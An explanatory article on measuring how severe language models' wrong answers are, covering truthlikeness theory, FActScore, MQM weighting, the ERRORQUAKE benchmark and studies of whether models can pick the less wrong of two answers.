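# Degrees of wrongness in language model answers, and whether models can detect partial errors

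## What it means for one wrong answer to be worse than another

Language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, write text by predicting, piece by piece, what comes next. Their wrong answers differ in how wrong they are. Researchers study these degrees of wrongness partly to measure how bad a model's mistakes are as well as how frequent, and partly to find out whether a model learns better when training penalizes serious mistakes more than slight ones.

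One example is the question of how much paracetamol a healthy adult may take in 24 hours. The usual limit is 4 grams. The table compares five wrong answers in four ways.

| Answer | Distance from 4 g | Claims that are wrong | Effect on someone who follows it | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Exactly 4.1 grams, without question." | 0.1 g | 1 of 1 | None worth noting | Emphatic |
| "0.4 grams." | 3.6 g | 1 of 1 | The pain continues | Plain |
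| "4 grams, or eight 500 mg tablets, at least four hours between doses. A committee of Swiss pharmacists set the limit in 1911." | 0 g | 1 of 4 (the committee is invented) | None | Plain |
| "I'm not sure, perhaps 5 grams. Check the leaflet." | 1 g | 1 of 1 | Some risk, less if the person checks | Low |
| "7 grams. Leave at least four hours between doses and avoid other medicines that contain paracetamol." | 3 g | 1 of 3 | Possible liver damage | Plain |

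The 0.4-gram answer is the worst of the five if they are ranked by distance from the truth. The 7-gram answer is closer to 4 but has the most dangerous consequences. It ranks second best by share of wrong content, because two of its three claims are correct. The 4.1-gram answer is harmless, but it is the worst if the answers are ranked by confidence.

Ranking wrong answers by their distance from the right one requires a scale. Doses already have one, but most answers are not numbers. *DiagnosticIQ* (2026), a benchmark (a standard test set) of industrial maintenance questions, builds a scale from meaning. It uses an embedding model to turn each answer option into a list of numbers, then ranks the wrong options by how close they are to the right one. A wrong answer that is close to the right one, or at least plausible, is a near miss. But closeness in meaning is an unreliable guide to anything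 else. An embedding may well place "open the valve" and "close the valve" close together because they share most of their words, even though they are opposite instructions.

Sometimes wrong answers can't be ranked by their distance from the truth. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, asked three chatbots what "PGGB" stands for. The chatbots answered with a statistical bandwidth, an investment fund and a "Perfect Guard Group Buy". All three were wrong, and none seems closer to the truth than the others. These answers are hallucinations, false or unsupported statements that a model presents as fact.

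The **share of the content** that is wrong is a measure suited to longer answers. The invented committee is a partial error, a fault in an answer that is otherwise correct. To compute the share, researchers split the text into atomic claims, single statements that can each be checked separately. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) count a biography with one falsehood as an error like any other, but concede that it would be natural there to measure degrees of hallucination by the number of errors. Even a one-word answer can be partly right. In the puzzles of *The Shared Word* (2026), one Dutch word has to fit three clues, and the annotators separated words that fit only one clue from words that fit none. The measure's weakness is that padding lowers the share without making the answer safer. Adding ten true sentences to the 7-gram answer would reduce the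 wrong share from a third to a thirteenth, but the answer would be just as dangerous.

**Consequence** depends on what someone does with the answer. Kalai and colleagues point out that a made-up acronym does less harm than a made-up load limit for a lift. Overstating the limit on the lift's sign is also worse than making a small slip while helping a student. *ERRORQUAKE* (Wang, 2026) contrasts a wrong publication date with a fabricated court opinion. Most people probably mean this sense when they call a mistake serious. It is also the hardest to score, because the same sentence can harm one reader and not another.

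**Confidence** is how certain an answer sounds. "Perhaps 5 grams, check the leaflet" and "5 grams" contain the same wrong number, but the first warns the reader. How much confidence matters depends mostly on the consequences of the error. An emphatic tone does no harm if the answer is 4.1 grams, but it does a good deal if the answer is 7.

From here on, "severity" means how bad an error is on a stated scale, which must be based on one or more of these senses. The error rate, by contrast, is the share of answers that are wrong, with each wrong answer counted once.

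### Detecting, locating and grading

Someone who checks an answer may be trying to detect an error (whether there is one), locate it (where it is) or grade it (how bad it is). Being good at one of these tasks does not necessarily mean being good at the others. A program that compares the dose in each answer with 4 detects the error in "7 grams" but misses the one about the Swiss committee. A reader who doubts the committee has located an error but still has to decide whether it matters.

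A grader can sometimes judge how wrong an answer is without locating the error. *Varying Shades of Wrong* (Yao, Ding and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of finding the shortest route through a network. If the true shortest length is 5, a route of length 8 is less wrong than one of length 11, even if no one knows where either route went wrong. A wrongness proxy is a computable score, like route length here, that stands in for how wrong an answer is. Yao and colleagues stress that such proxies are imperfect.

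Two raters can also agree that something is an error but disagree about how serious it is. *Do Large Language Models Judge Error Severity Like Humans?* (2025) compared how people and models rated errors of age, colour, type and gender. When the raters had images as well as text, people placed colour errors about 20 points away from age errors on the rating scale, while GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, placed the two about 2 points apart, a difference that could be due to chance. People rated type errors much like age errors, but GPT-4o placed those 13 points apart. So a model that notices every error could still rank them in an order that people would reject.

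### Probabilities, judges and rewards

Experiments on degrees of wrongness rely on a small stock of machinery.

A model builds its answer from tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The word DEEPSEEK, in an example from Kalai and colleagues, splits into D, EEP, SEE and K. At each step the model gives every token in its vocabulary a probability, given the text so far, and the software picks one. The probability of the whole answer is the product of these **token probabilities**:

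p(w₁ … wₙ) = p(w₁) × p(w₂ | w₁) × … × p(wₙ | w₁ … wₙ₋₁)

If an answer has three tokens with probabilities 0.9, 0.8 and 0.5, the probability of the whole answer is their product, 0.36. Researchers often use the negative natural logarithm of the product instead, which is about 1.02 here. A lower value means a more probable answer. Each extra token shrinks the product, so long answers look improbable whatever their quality. Dividing the negative logarithm by the number of tokens corrects for this. In the example, the result is about 0.34, which corresponds to a typical probability of 0.71 per token.

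Token probability is an easily computed proxy for confidence, but it applies to a particular wording, not to the claim itself. For example, "4 grams" and "4,000 milligrams" make the same claim but split the probability between them. Token probability also doesn't reliably show how close a wrong answer came to being right. *The Shape of Wisdom* (2026) took questions that models had answered wrongly in open form and asked them again as multiple choice. Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model from Meta, then picked the right option in at least three of four orderings of the options for 60% of the questions it had missed; the still smaller Llama-3.2-1B did so for 6%. A measure drawn from the models' internal states separated these recoverable errors from the others better than confidence did. In one comparison, it scored 0.74 to 0.84, depending on the model, against 0.36 to 0.74 for confidence, where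 0.5 is chance. The comparison slightly favored the internal measure, because computing it requires knowing the right answer and computing confidence does not.

An **LLM judge** is a large language model (LLM) that researchers prompt to score or compare answers. The judge in *PhantomBench* (2026) decides only whether a reply declines to answer. On 120 replies that four people had also labelled, it agreed with the other annotators at least as often as any one person did. This is good evidence that it can answer a yes/no question about the form of a reply, but little evidence that it can grade how wrong an answer is. Kalai and colleagues note that judges sometimes accept long, incorrect answers even when judging only whether a mathematics answer is right or wrong.

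A **verifier** checks an answer for errors, often to provide a training signal. It can be another language model or an ordinary program. SWE-bench, a benchmark of real software problems, checks a model's fix by running tests on it.

A **preference pair** consists of two answers to the same question, one marked as preferred and the other as rejected. Training on such pairs raises the probability of the preferred answer relative to the rejected one. Usually the preferred answer is right or at least good. Yao and colleagues build wrong-over-wrong pairs, in which both answers are wrong but the preferred one is less wrong, such as 4.1 grams over 7 grams. A plain pair records which answer is better but not by how much, so a preference for 4.1 over 4.2 would be recorded the same way.

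In **reinforcement learning**, the model writes its own answers, and a verifier, judge or other scoring method gives each one a number, the **reward**. Training then makes answers with high rewards more likely. A common method compares each reward with the average for the same question. Suppose a model writes four answers about paracetamol, one right and three wrong, and the reward is binary, with 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. The average is 0.25. The right answer is 0.75 above it, and the 4.1-gram and 7-gram answers are both 0.25 below it, so training discourages those two equally. A graded reward, which gives partial credit, could score them differently.

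**Calibration** is the match between a model's confidence and how often it is right. The classic comparison, which Kalai and colleagues take from the statistician A. P. Dawid, is with a weather forecaster: on the days when the forecast gives a 70% chance of rain, it should rain about 70% of the time. To put a number on the mismatch, researchers sort answers into bins by confidence, take the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each bin, and average the gaps, weighted by the number of answers. The result is the expected calibration error. For 100 answers it might look like this:

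| Average confidence | Answers | Right | Accuracy | Gap | Weighted gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 60 | 45 | 0.75 | 0.20 | 0.120 |
| 0.65 | 30 | 18 | 0.60 | 0.05 | 0.015 |
| 0.35 | 10 | 4 | 0.40 | 0.05 | 0.005 |

The expected calibration error is the sum of the last column, 0.14. Most of it comes from the top row, where the model is overconfident. The total would stay the same if the 15 wrong answers in that row changed from 4.1 grams to 7 grams. A model can also have a low calibration error and still make many errors. Kalai and colleagues observe that a model that is always wrong and reports 0% confidence each time has a calibration error of zero.

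### Why every wrong answer usually counts the same

The usual scores mostly don't take severity into account. Of ten influential benchmarks that Kalai and colleagues reviewed in 2025, nine grade answers only as correct or incorrect. The exception, WildBench, uses LLM judges to grade replies to real user requests on a ten-point scale, but under its rubric an honest "I don't know" may score lower than a fair reply with factual errors. *The Missing "I Don't Know"* (2026) criticizes four other widely used tests, MMLU, HellaSwag, HumanEval and GSM8K, for giving no credit for declining to answer, even though a wrong answer in medical or legal use can do far more harm than no answer.

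On SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions, Kalai and colleagues found that OpenAI's o4-mini answered 20.6% correctly and its GPT-5-mini 16.0%. But o4-mini also gave wrong answers to 76.8% of the questions, against 20.8% for GPT-5-mini, which declined to answer most of the rest. Reporting the error rate alongside accuracy shows this difference, but not how severe the errors are. Wang reports pairs of models with nearly equal error rates whose errors differ in severity. OpenAI's published guidance for its models, as Kalai and colleagues describe it, doesn't distinguish among wrong answers either. It ranks a correct answer above no answer, and no answer above any wrong one.

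Scores of this kind can also shape the training of models that never train on the benchmark directly, because developers choose data, model designs and algorithms partly by benchmark results. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) argues that reward models, which supply the reward in much reinforcement learning, likewise score a guess higher than an admission of ignorance.

There are decent reasons to grade answers only as right or wrong. This requires only an answer key, and even the key can be incomplete. *The Shared Word* found some valid alternatives among answers first marked wrong, and it describes annotating all 18,866 distinct wrong responses in its experiments by hand as infeasible. Kalai and colleagues write that penalties matching real harm might be ideal, but they consider them impractical because the harm varies with the problem, the application and the users. They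 list as a limitation that their own theory does not distinguish between errors of different magnitudes.

Scoring answers only as right or wrong is least useful on tasks too hard for the model, where every attempt fails and scores zero. Any information about which attempt came closest then has to come from comparing the wrong answers with each other. Yao and colleagues designed their experiments for this situation.

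## How the severity of an error is measured

Ranking two wrong answers requires a standard for what makes one less wrong than the other. Philosophers have worked on this problem since the early 1960s under the name truthlikeness. They became interested in it because most past scientific theories turned out to be false, so if science makes progress, some false theories must be closer to the truth than others. The solar system has eight planets, and in a simple example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Truthlikeness* (2001), "nine" is closer to the truth than "nine billion". Most proposed definitions fail on harder cases, and the surviving ones depend on choices that other people could reasonably make differently.

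### Is there an objective degree of wrongness?

In 1963, Karl Popper made the first serious attempt to define how close a theory is to the truth. He divided a theory's logical consequences into true and false ones. By his definition, theory A is closer to the truth than theory B if A keeps all of B's true consequences, adds no false ones, and either gains a true one or drops a false one.

Pavel Tichý and David Miller independently proved in 1974 that, under Popper's definition, one false theory can never be closer to the truth than another. *Why Popper's definition of truthlikeness fails* (Oddie and Cevolani, 2022) gives a short version of the proof. Its two steps also apply to answers about the paracetamol limit, where the true figure is 4 grams.

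A model could give the false answer "7 grams" and add the correct advice to leave four hours between doses. The longer answer has a new true consequence, the advice. It also has a new false consequence, the combined statement "the limit is 7 grams and doses should be four hours apart". That statement is false because its first half is false, and the shorter answer doesn't imply it.

Removing a falsehood fails in a similar way. Shortening "7 grams, and a Swiss committee chose that limit" to "7 grams" removes a false consequence, but it also removes a true one, "if the limit is 7 grams, a Swiss committee chose it". That statement is true because logicians count any if-then statement as true when its first part is false. Neither change moves the answer closer to the truth by Popper's definition.

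Miller (1977), in *On Distance from the Truth as a True Distance*, tried to repair the idea by defining the distance between theories directly. In his system, strengthening a false theory with any further claim moves it closer to the truth, even if that claim is false. Miller saw "plenty of reasons for being unhappy" with this. Popper's fallback of comparing only the true consequences has the same flaw. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's example, the claim that there are nine planets, all made of green cheese, would count as closer to the truth than the claim that there are nine. A chatbot scored this way could raise the score of a wrong answer by adding invented claims.

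Tichý proposed listing the basic facts and counting how many a theory gets wrong, which is closer to common sense. In his example, the three basic facts are whether the weather is hot, whether it is rainy and whether it is windy. If it is all three, "cold, rainy and windy" contains one error, "cold, dry and windy" contains two, and "cold, dry and still" contains three.

Miller objected that the count depends on the vocabulary. He introduced the words "Minnesotan", for weather that is either hot and rainy or cold and dry, and "Arizonan", for weather that is either hot and windy or cold and still. Anyone who knows whether it is hot, Minnesotan and Arizonan can work out whether it is hot, rainy and windy, so both vocabularies can describe every possible state of the weather, but switching to the new words reverses the error counts.

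| | In ordinary terms | Errors | In Miller's terms | Errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Truth | hot, rainy, windy | 0 | hot, Minnesotan, Arizonan | 0 |
| Theory A | cold, rainy, windy | 1 | cold, not Minnesotan, not Arizonan | 3 |
| Theory B | cold, dry, windy | 2 | cold, Minnesotan, not Arizonan | 2 |
| Theory C | cold, dry, still | 3 | cold, Minnesotan, Arizonan | 1 |

Theory A is wrong only about the temperature, but both of Miller's words compare the temperature with something else, so that one mistake makes all three entries wrong. Theory C is wrong about everything, but its mistakes cancel out in the comparisons.

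Logic alone doesn't favor the ordinary weather words over Miller's. "Minnesotan" may seem artificial because it is defined using "hot" and "rainy", but someone who grew up with Miller's vocabulary could define "rainy" as "Minnesotan if hot, and not Minnesotan if cold", and find that equally contrived.

Supporters of the similarity approach have two better replies. One is that some words refer to real features of the world and others don't, that science gradually finds out which, and that errors should be counted in the terms of our best theories. But then nobody can estimate how close a theory is to the truth without first knowing which terms refer to real features. The other reply, which Tichý made in 1978, is that the two vocabularies don't describe the same possibilities. In ordinary terms "cold, rainy and windy" is one step from the truth, while its supposed translation is three steps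 away, so the two can't describe the same possibility. This removes the contradiction, but it implies that two groups of forecasters could make the same prediction on the same evidence, and one would be close to the truth and the other far from it.

The reversal also occurs with ordinary words. Suppose a chemist was born in 1900 and died in 1970, aged 70. One biography gives the dates as 1910 to 1980, and another as 1910 to 1970. If the checker looks at birth year and death year, the first biography has two errors and the second has one. If the checker looks at birth year and age at death, the first has one error, because the age of 70 is right, and the second has two. Death year and age at death are both natural things to ask about, so appealing to the real features of the world doesn't help much in choosing between them. The checker can choose based on what the reader wants to know. Once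 that purpose fixes the list of facts that matter, the count has a definite answer, which is probably as objective as scoring chatbot answers can be.

A measure of error also has to handle answers that leave something out. The answer "cold and dry" gets two things wrong and doesn't mention the wind, while "cold, dry and still" gets all three wrong. One way to score the omission is to average over the possibilities it leaves open. "Cold and dry" then has 2.5 errors, fewer than the 3 in the full answer. The philosopher Ilkka Niiniluoto proposed a measure that also gives credit for being informative. It gives "cold and dry" a score of 3.5, which is worse than the full answer. A benchmark designer faces the same choice when scoring a model that answers half a question and declines the other half.

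### Shares, distances and weights

Researchers who score language models get around these problems by fixing the parts or the scale in advance. If a question has a set number of parts, such as the blanks in a puzzle, the score can be the share that the model gets right:

score = correct parts ÷ all parts

A puzzle with several parts can be scored by the fraction answered correctly. An answer with four of five blanks right scores 0.8. The puzzle's author defines the parts, so there is no dispute about what counts as one. The score can mislead when the parts depend on each other. In a crossword, one wrong word may cause errors in three others, and the solver loses four points for a single mistake.

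For tasks with a numerical result, researchers can measure the distance from the best possible answer and divide it by the largest possible distance. In the shortest-route example from the previous section, the formula is:

score = 1 − (length − shortest) ÷ (longest − shortest)

If the shortest route has length 5 and the longest possible route has length 15, a route of length 8 scores 0.7 and a route of length 11 scores 0.4. If the longest possible route were 11, the same two answers would score 0.5 and 0. Their order stays the same, but the gap between their scores grows from 0.3 to 0.5, which matters if the score is used as a training reward.

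For some quantities, even the ranking of errors is open to dispute. If the true limit is 4 grams, an answer of 2 grams is closer than 7 by subtraction (off by 2 grams rather than 3), but 7 is closer by ratio, because it is 1.75 times the true value while 2 is half of it. Miller argued in 1975 that a suitable change of scale can always reverse the ranking of two numerical predictions. Eyre (2024), in *Corroboration and uncertainty*, replies that this holds only if the numbers are perfectly exact. Real measurements and predictions have margins of error, and he argues that accounting for them keeps the ranking the same when the scale changes, at least in some important cases. This may well be enough for comparing scientific theories, but it is less useful for a chatbot's answer of "7 grams", which comes with no margin of error.

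Long answers have no fixed parts, so someone has to create them. The best-known method is FActScore, which Min, Krishna, Lyu and colleagues introduced in 2023 in *FActScore*. A language model splits a text, in their case a biography, into atomic claims, and a checker compares each claim with a trusted source such as Wikipedia:

FActScore = supported claims ÷ all claims

A model's score is the average over all the biographies it agrees to write. The 2023 version of ChatGPT scored 58%. Min and colleagues openly assume that every claim is equally important. The score also depends on how each biography is split into claims. With the chemist's dates, a program that extracts "died aged 60" as a separate claim will find an error that a program that extracts only years would miss.

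Professional translators dropped the assumption of equal importance long ago. Under Multidimensional Quality Metrics (MQM), a widely used system for grading translations, an annotator marks each error and labels it minor, major or critical. A minor error is one that a reader notices but isn't misled by, while a major error may mislead. A critical error could do serious harm. A common set of weights gives:

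penalty = 1 × minor + 5 × major + 25 × critical

Users then divide the penalty by the length of the text. The weights are conventions that vary. In *Experts, Errors, and Context*, Freitag, Foster, Grangier and colleagues (2021) used a weight of 1 for most minor errors, 5 for most major errors, 0.1 for minor punctuation errors, and 25 for passages too garbled to count as a translation.

Weighting errors by severity can change which of two answers counts as worse. For example, two biographies might make 20 claims each. Biography A invents a criminal conviction and is otherwise correct, while Biography B has three wrong dates.

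| | Errors | Share of claims wrong | Weighted penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biography A | 1 invented conviction (critical) | 5% | 25 |
| Biography B | 3 wrong dates (minor) | 15% | 3 |

Biography B is three times as bad as biography A by the plain count, but A is about eight times as bad as B by the weighted count. A becomes the worse biography once a false conviction weighs more than three times as much as a wrong date. Most people would probably accept a ratio above three, and many would set it well above 25. The labels matter as much as the weights. An annotator who called all four errors major would give A a penalty of 5 and B a penalty of 15, making B the worse biography again.

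Doctors can set the labels more concretely by asking what would happen to the patient. For *A framework to assess clinical safety and hallucination rates of LLMs for medical text summarisation* (Asgari et al., 2025), clinicians checked notes that a language model had written from transcripts of consultations. They classed an error as major if, left uncorrected, it could affect the patient's diagnosis or treatment. They found hallucinations in 191 of the 12,999 sentences in the notes (1.47%), 84 of them major. The notes left out 1,712 of the 49,590 sentences in the transcripts (3.45%), and 286 of these omissions were major. Omissions were more than twice as common as hallucinations, but major omissions (0.58%) and major hallucinations (0.65%) were about equally common. The comparison is rough because the hallucination rate is a share of the notes and the omission rate is a share of the transcripts.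 Still, a hospital that looked only at the overall rates would probably overestimate the risk from omissions relative to hallucinations.

Some benchmarks add only one category between right and wrong. *CRAG* (Yang, Sun, Xin and colleagues, 2024), which tests models on factual questions they answer using retrieved documents, gives 1 point for a perfect answer, 0.5 for an acceptable one with harmless errors, 0 for no answer and −1 for a wrong one. When a program grades the answers instead of a person, "perfect" and "acceptable" are merged, so the middle category disappears. A label like "partially correct" also doesn't show which sense of wrongness was used. The 7-gram paracetamol answer is partially correct by its share of true claims, but wrong by CRAG's rule, because its error isn't harmless.

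### ERRORQUAKE

Wang's ERRORQUAKE uses a much finer scale, scoring every answer from 0 to 4 in steps of half a point. Its 10,000 factual questions cover eight fields, including law, biology and finance, at five levels of difficulty. Wang put them to 21 open-weight models, which anyone can download.

| Score | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Correct | |
| 1 | Minor imprecision | Wrong middle name |
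| 2 | Moderate error | Wrong year for a major event |
| 3 | Major error | Wrong person credited with an event |
| 4 | Major fabrication | An invented statute or court case |

Half points cover intermediate cases, such as 3.5 for an invention confined to one part of the answer. The scale combines several senses of wrongness from the previous section. Scores in the lower half depend mostly on whether a reader would be misled, a 2.5 can reflect the number of wrong claims, and the top scores depend on how confidently the model presents something it made up. An invented but harmless detail could therefore receive a more severe score than a dangerously wrong dose.

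To summarize each model's errors in one number, Wang borrows a law from seismology. Strong earthquakes are rarer than weak ones, and the Gutenberg–Richter law describes how quickly they become rarer:

log₁₀ N(m) = a − b × m

Here N(m) is the number of errors with a severity of m or more. Each extra point of severity makes errors ten times rarer if b is 1, but only about three times rarer if b is 0.5. So a low b means that a model's serious errors are common relative to its smaller ones. Their absolute number also depends on the value of a.

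Wang estimates b from the errors above some cutoff, and a statistical procedure picks the cutoff separately for each model:

b = 0.434 ÷ (average severity above the cutoff − cutoff + 0.25)

The paper's main example compares DeepSeek-V3.2 with Mistral's Ministral-14B, which both answered about 58.6% of the questions wrong. Wang's own error counts, scaled up from about 4,000 answers per model, don't support the conclusion that DeepSeek-V3.2's errors are more dangerous, although its lower b (0.655, compared with 1.122 for Ministral-14B) seems to suggest this.

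| Severity at or above | DeepSeek-V3.2, errors per million answers | Ministral-14B, errors per million answers |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 150,125 | 208,218 |
| 2.0 | 69,424 | 99,975 |
| 2.5 | 11,028 | 18,291 |
| 3.0 | 4,261 | 4,260 |
| 3.5 | 501 | 752 |

Each model has about 17 such answers at 3.0 and above. At every other threshold, Ministral-14B made more errors. The values of b differ largely because the cutoffs differ. The procedure set the cutoff at 0.5 for DeepSeek-V3.2, so its b describes all of its errors, and at 2.5 for Ministral-14B, so its b describes only the serious ones. With a cutoff of 2.5 for both, the formula and the counts in the table give a b of 0.93 for DeepSeek-V3.2 and 1.12 for Ministral-14B. That smaller gap is based on about 44 and 73 answers and could easily be due to chance.

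A different problem with the headline result is that the paper's human study was too small to support it. Wang reports that 85 of the 210 possible pairs of models had error rates within 5 percentage points of each other but clearly different values of b, and says that this count is based on severity scores from human raters. It takes 21 models to make 210 pairs, but the human study described in the paper covered only 15 models, which make 105 pairs, and 519 answers, or about 35 per model. By Wang's own formula, 35 ratings and a b of about 1 give a standard error of at least 0.18, so two models' values of b would have to differ by about 0.5 to be distinguishable. The human-based values range from 0.72 to 1.27, so this would be possible only for models near opposite ends of the range.

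Wang also mentions a much larger set of 186,521 human-consensus scores, but the appendix cited for it contains only figures from LLM judges. The paper doesn't explain who rated so many answers or how, and Wang's June 2026 deposit on the research archive Zenodo contains the paper without data or code. The paper does document a count of 31 pairs from LLM judges, but this count depends heavily on the cutoff. With the same cutoff for every model, it ranges from 38 pairs at a cutoff of 2.0 to 2 pairs at 3.0.

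In Wang's study, LLM judges graded severity less consistently than people did. Two judges scored each answer, and a third settled large disagreements. On a measure of agreement where 1 is perfect, a single judge reached 0.37 and the average of two judges 0.55, compared with 0.66 for a single human rater and 0.85 for the average of three. People and judges agreed more closely about models than about single answers. Their rankings of the 15 models by b had a correlation of 0.89, although the small human samples make that figure uncertain too.

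The judges mostly err by rating answers as more wrong than they are. One person reviewed 340 answers that the judges had scored 2.0 and found that 114, about a third, deserved 0 or 0.5. Typically, the answer was correct but surrounded by caveats, which the judge mistook for doubt. Other answers had rounded a number or used a synonym. In a pilot with 100 answers, the judges caught every answer that a human rater scored 2.5 or higher, but fewer than one in five of the answers they scored that high deserved it. LLM judges of this kind seem fairly safe for screening for serious errors if a person checks the results. Their raw counts of serious errors are probably much too high, and a model that hedges its correct answers may look worse than it is.

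Wang planned several checks before running the study, including one of whether the ranking of models by b would stay similar on a coarser scale. Wang reports that this check failed. The target was a correlation of at least 0.85 with the original ranking, but merging the nine levels into seven gave 0.43, and merging them into five gave 0.16. Wang concludes that users must keep the full scale. But the rater in the pilot could reliably tell only six of the nine levels apart, so the ranking seems to depend on distinctions finer than people can make.

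Wang also expected no clear relation between model size and b, but found that larger models had lower values, with a correlation of −0.56 across 14 models of the standard "dense" design, in which the whole network works on every token. This would mean that as models grow, a larger share of their remaining errors is serious. But the correlation becomes +0.84 with a fixed cutoff of 1.5, and +0.79 with 0.5. Wang explains this by saying that the procedure covers only the most severe errors while the fixed cutoffs include all the others as well, and that the two trends run in opposite directions. That can't be right for the two models with the lowest b, Gemma-2-27B and Seed-OSS-36B, because the procedure chose a cutoff of 0.5 for both, so their values describe all of their errors. In absolute terms, the smallest models did worst. Gemma-3-4B and Llama-3.2-3B made 50,000 to 63,000 errors of severity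 3 or more per million answers, while none of the larger models made more than 18,000.

The human raters also sorted errors by their cause. Among the mildest errors, 71% were failures to recall a fact and none were fabrications. Among the most severe, 39% were fabrications. Wang takes this to mean that severe errors are different in kind from mild ones. That may be true, but the difference is partly built into the scale, which defines scores of 3.5 and 4 as fabrication.

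The basic claim that models with similar error rates can differ in how severe their errors are doesn't depend on b. Llama-3.1-8B answered 60.7% of the questions wrongly and Qwen3-Next-80B 59.2%, but Llama made errors of severity 3 or more at a rate of 9,750 per million answers, against 3,252 for Qwen. That is about 39 answers against 13, a difference that is unlikely to be chance. Wang ran this comparison on all the pairs with similar error rates and found a significant difference in 58 of them. The largest ratio in the published counts, between Gemma-3-4B and EuroLLM-9B, is about 3.5, which is smaller than the order of magnitude Wang describes. Some of the difference may also come from the judges, whose rate of exaggerated scores varied from 15% to 55% depending on the model.

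This work comes from one independent researcher, who used questions written by a language model, and it needs replication. Wang left out proprietary models. The results also exclude three reasoning models, which write out long working before they answer, because the 500-token limit cut off their responses. Most leading models of 2026 are proprietary or reasoning models, so the results provide little evidence about how severe their errors are.

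## Whether models can tell which of two wrong answers is less wrong

Choosing the less wrong of two answers should be easier than scoring each on a severity scale, because the judge only has to compare them and doesn't have to apply a scale consistently. In October 2024 Yao and colleagues published what appears to be the first direct test of whether language models can make this choice. They also tested whether a model improves when trained on such choices, using only pairs in which both answers are wrong. Their main experiments used Meta's small Llama3-8B and OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o. Newer models have since replaced all three, so the exact scores are a poor guide to how a current model would perform, but the problems with interpreting the scores are likely to apply to newer models too.

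### Four tasks and five ways of choosing

Yao and colleagues chose four tasks that each have a wrongness proxy.

| Task | What the model does | Wrongness proxy | Questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge Crosswords | Picks the option that fills three linked blanks correctly | Share of blanks filled correctly | 625 |
| Biographies | Writes the life of a named person | FActScore | 625 |
| COM² | Answers a multiple-choice question about everyday events | Plausibility score from Vera, a separate model | 625 |
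| NLGraph | Finds the shortest route through a network | Closeness of the route's length to the shortest | 380 |

The commonsense proxy is the most doubtful of the four. In one question, Noah buys Everly a gift and picks her up at the airport, and the model has to say what she wants to do after both events. Vera ranks "says thank you" first, then "is shocked", then "goes out to eat", then "rests". Many people would rank going out to eat above being shocked, because being shocked isn't something people want to do, so a judge that disagrees with Vera here may well be right.

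Each of the three models answered every question ten times. Yao and colleagues discarded the right answers, paired up the wrong ones and tried five ways of choosing the less wrong answer in a pair:

- Length. The longer answer wins, on the theory that it contains more reasoning. This is a baseline that any real method should beat.
- Frequency. The answer that the model gave more often in its ten attempts wins. This doesn't work for biographies, because no two are the same.
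- Token probability. The answer with the lower negative log probability wins.
- Comparison. An LLM judge reads both answers, reasons briefly and names the better one. It then repeats the comparison with the answers in the opposite order, and the choice counts only if it picks the same answer both times.
- Scoring. An LLM judge reads five answers to the same question and gives each a whole number from 0 to 5 for correctness. The higher score wins. Yao and colleagues then keep only the half or the tenth of the pairs with the widest score gaps.

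A choice counts as correct if it agrees with the proxy. The proxy can't replace the judge in practice, because computing it usually requires the right answer, and the method is meant for tasks where nobody knows it. The judge is asked about correctness and isn't told that all the answers are wrong.

### How often the models chose correctly

Yao and colleagues found that, across the methods and judges, the models' choices of the less wrong answer agreed with the proxy 55.3% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. GPT-4o was the best judge, but its results depend heavily on which pairs it is allowed to skip.

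| GPT-4o's method | Pairs kept | Agreement with the proxy |
|---|---|---|
| Comparison in one order | All | 56.2% |
| Comparison in both orders | Those with consistent choices | 62.4% |
| Scoring | All, with ties counted as wrong | 39.3% |
| Scoring | Half with the widest gaps | 64.1% |
| Scoring | Tenth with the widest gaps | 70.9% |

The 70.9% in the last row is the paper's main result. The 39.3% is below chance because GPT-4o often gave both answers the same score. In the half of the pairs with the narrower gaps, only about 14.5% of its choices were correct, so most of those pairs must have been ties, which makes ties more than a third of the total. If ties were broken at random, GPT-4o would be right on about 57% to 59% of all pairs, close to its 56.2% from direct comparison. So GPT-4o was only slightly better than chance at ranking an arbitrary pair of wrong answers, but a good deal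 better on the few pairs where it gave the two answers very different scores. That may be enough for producing training data, where discarding nine pairs out of ten does little harm, but it isn't enough for grading, where every answer needs a score.

The order of the answers strongly affected the models' choices. GPT-4o made the same choice in both orders for 59.8% of pairs, Llama3-8B for 28.6% and GPT-3.5 for 12.8%. A judge that chose at random would be consistent in half of the pairs, so the two weaker models were probably choosing mostly by position. Dropping the inconsistent pairs raises the accuracy figure without any improvement in skill, because a judge that reverses its choice is right in one order and wrong in the other. Those pairs pull the average toward 50%.

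With only the widest gaps kept, two simpler methods, frequency and token probability, averaged 55.4% and 56.6%, about the same as two-order comparison, which averaged 56.4% over the judges. Scoring averaged 61.9%. Length came to 47.4%, so the longer of two wrong answers was slightly more likely to be the worse one.

Some pairs were also much easier than others. Yao and colleagues broke down the crossword results by the number of blanks filled correctly. For this analysis, they included right answers, which have all three blanks correct.

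| Correct blanks in the two answers | GPT-4o, widest half of gaps | GPT-4o, widest tenth |
|---|---|---|
| 3 and 0 | 91.7% | 95.8% |
| 3 and 1 | 89.5% | 94.0% |
| 3 and 2 | 72.4% | 79.2% |
| 2 and 0 | 81.2% | 82.9% |
| 2 and 1 | 76.4% | 86.7% |
| 1 and 0 | 50.8% | 52.9% |

GPT-4o could usually spot an answer with two correct blanks, but it was close to guessing when it had to choose between an answer with one correct blank and an answer with none. One explanation is that it solved the puzzle itself and marked each answer against its own solution. This fits the paper's finding that judges were better at ranking wrong answers on tasks they were good at themselves.

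If that is how the judging works, it should fail on problems the judge can't solve, and it mostly did. Yao and colleagues tried a harder set of network problems, where the judges' accuracy was about 20%, and a set of chess puzzles, where they chose the best of four moves 46% of the time. Stockfish, a chess engine, supplied the moves and rated each by the player's chance of winning. On these tasks GPT-4o's widest-tenth result fell from 70.9% to 54.1%. The best result was 64.2%, from GPT-3.5 with two-order comparison. That figure probably covers a small part of the data, because GPT-3.5 had been consistent on very few pairs in the main tasks. The drop is a serious problem for the method, because wrong-over-wrong preferences are wanted for tasks the models can't solve.

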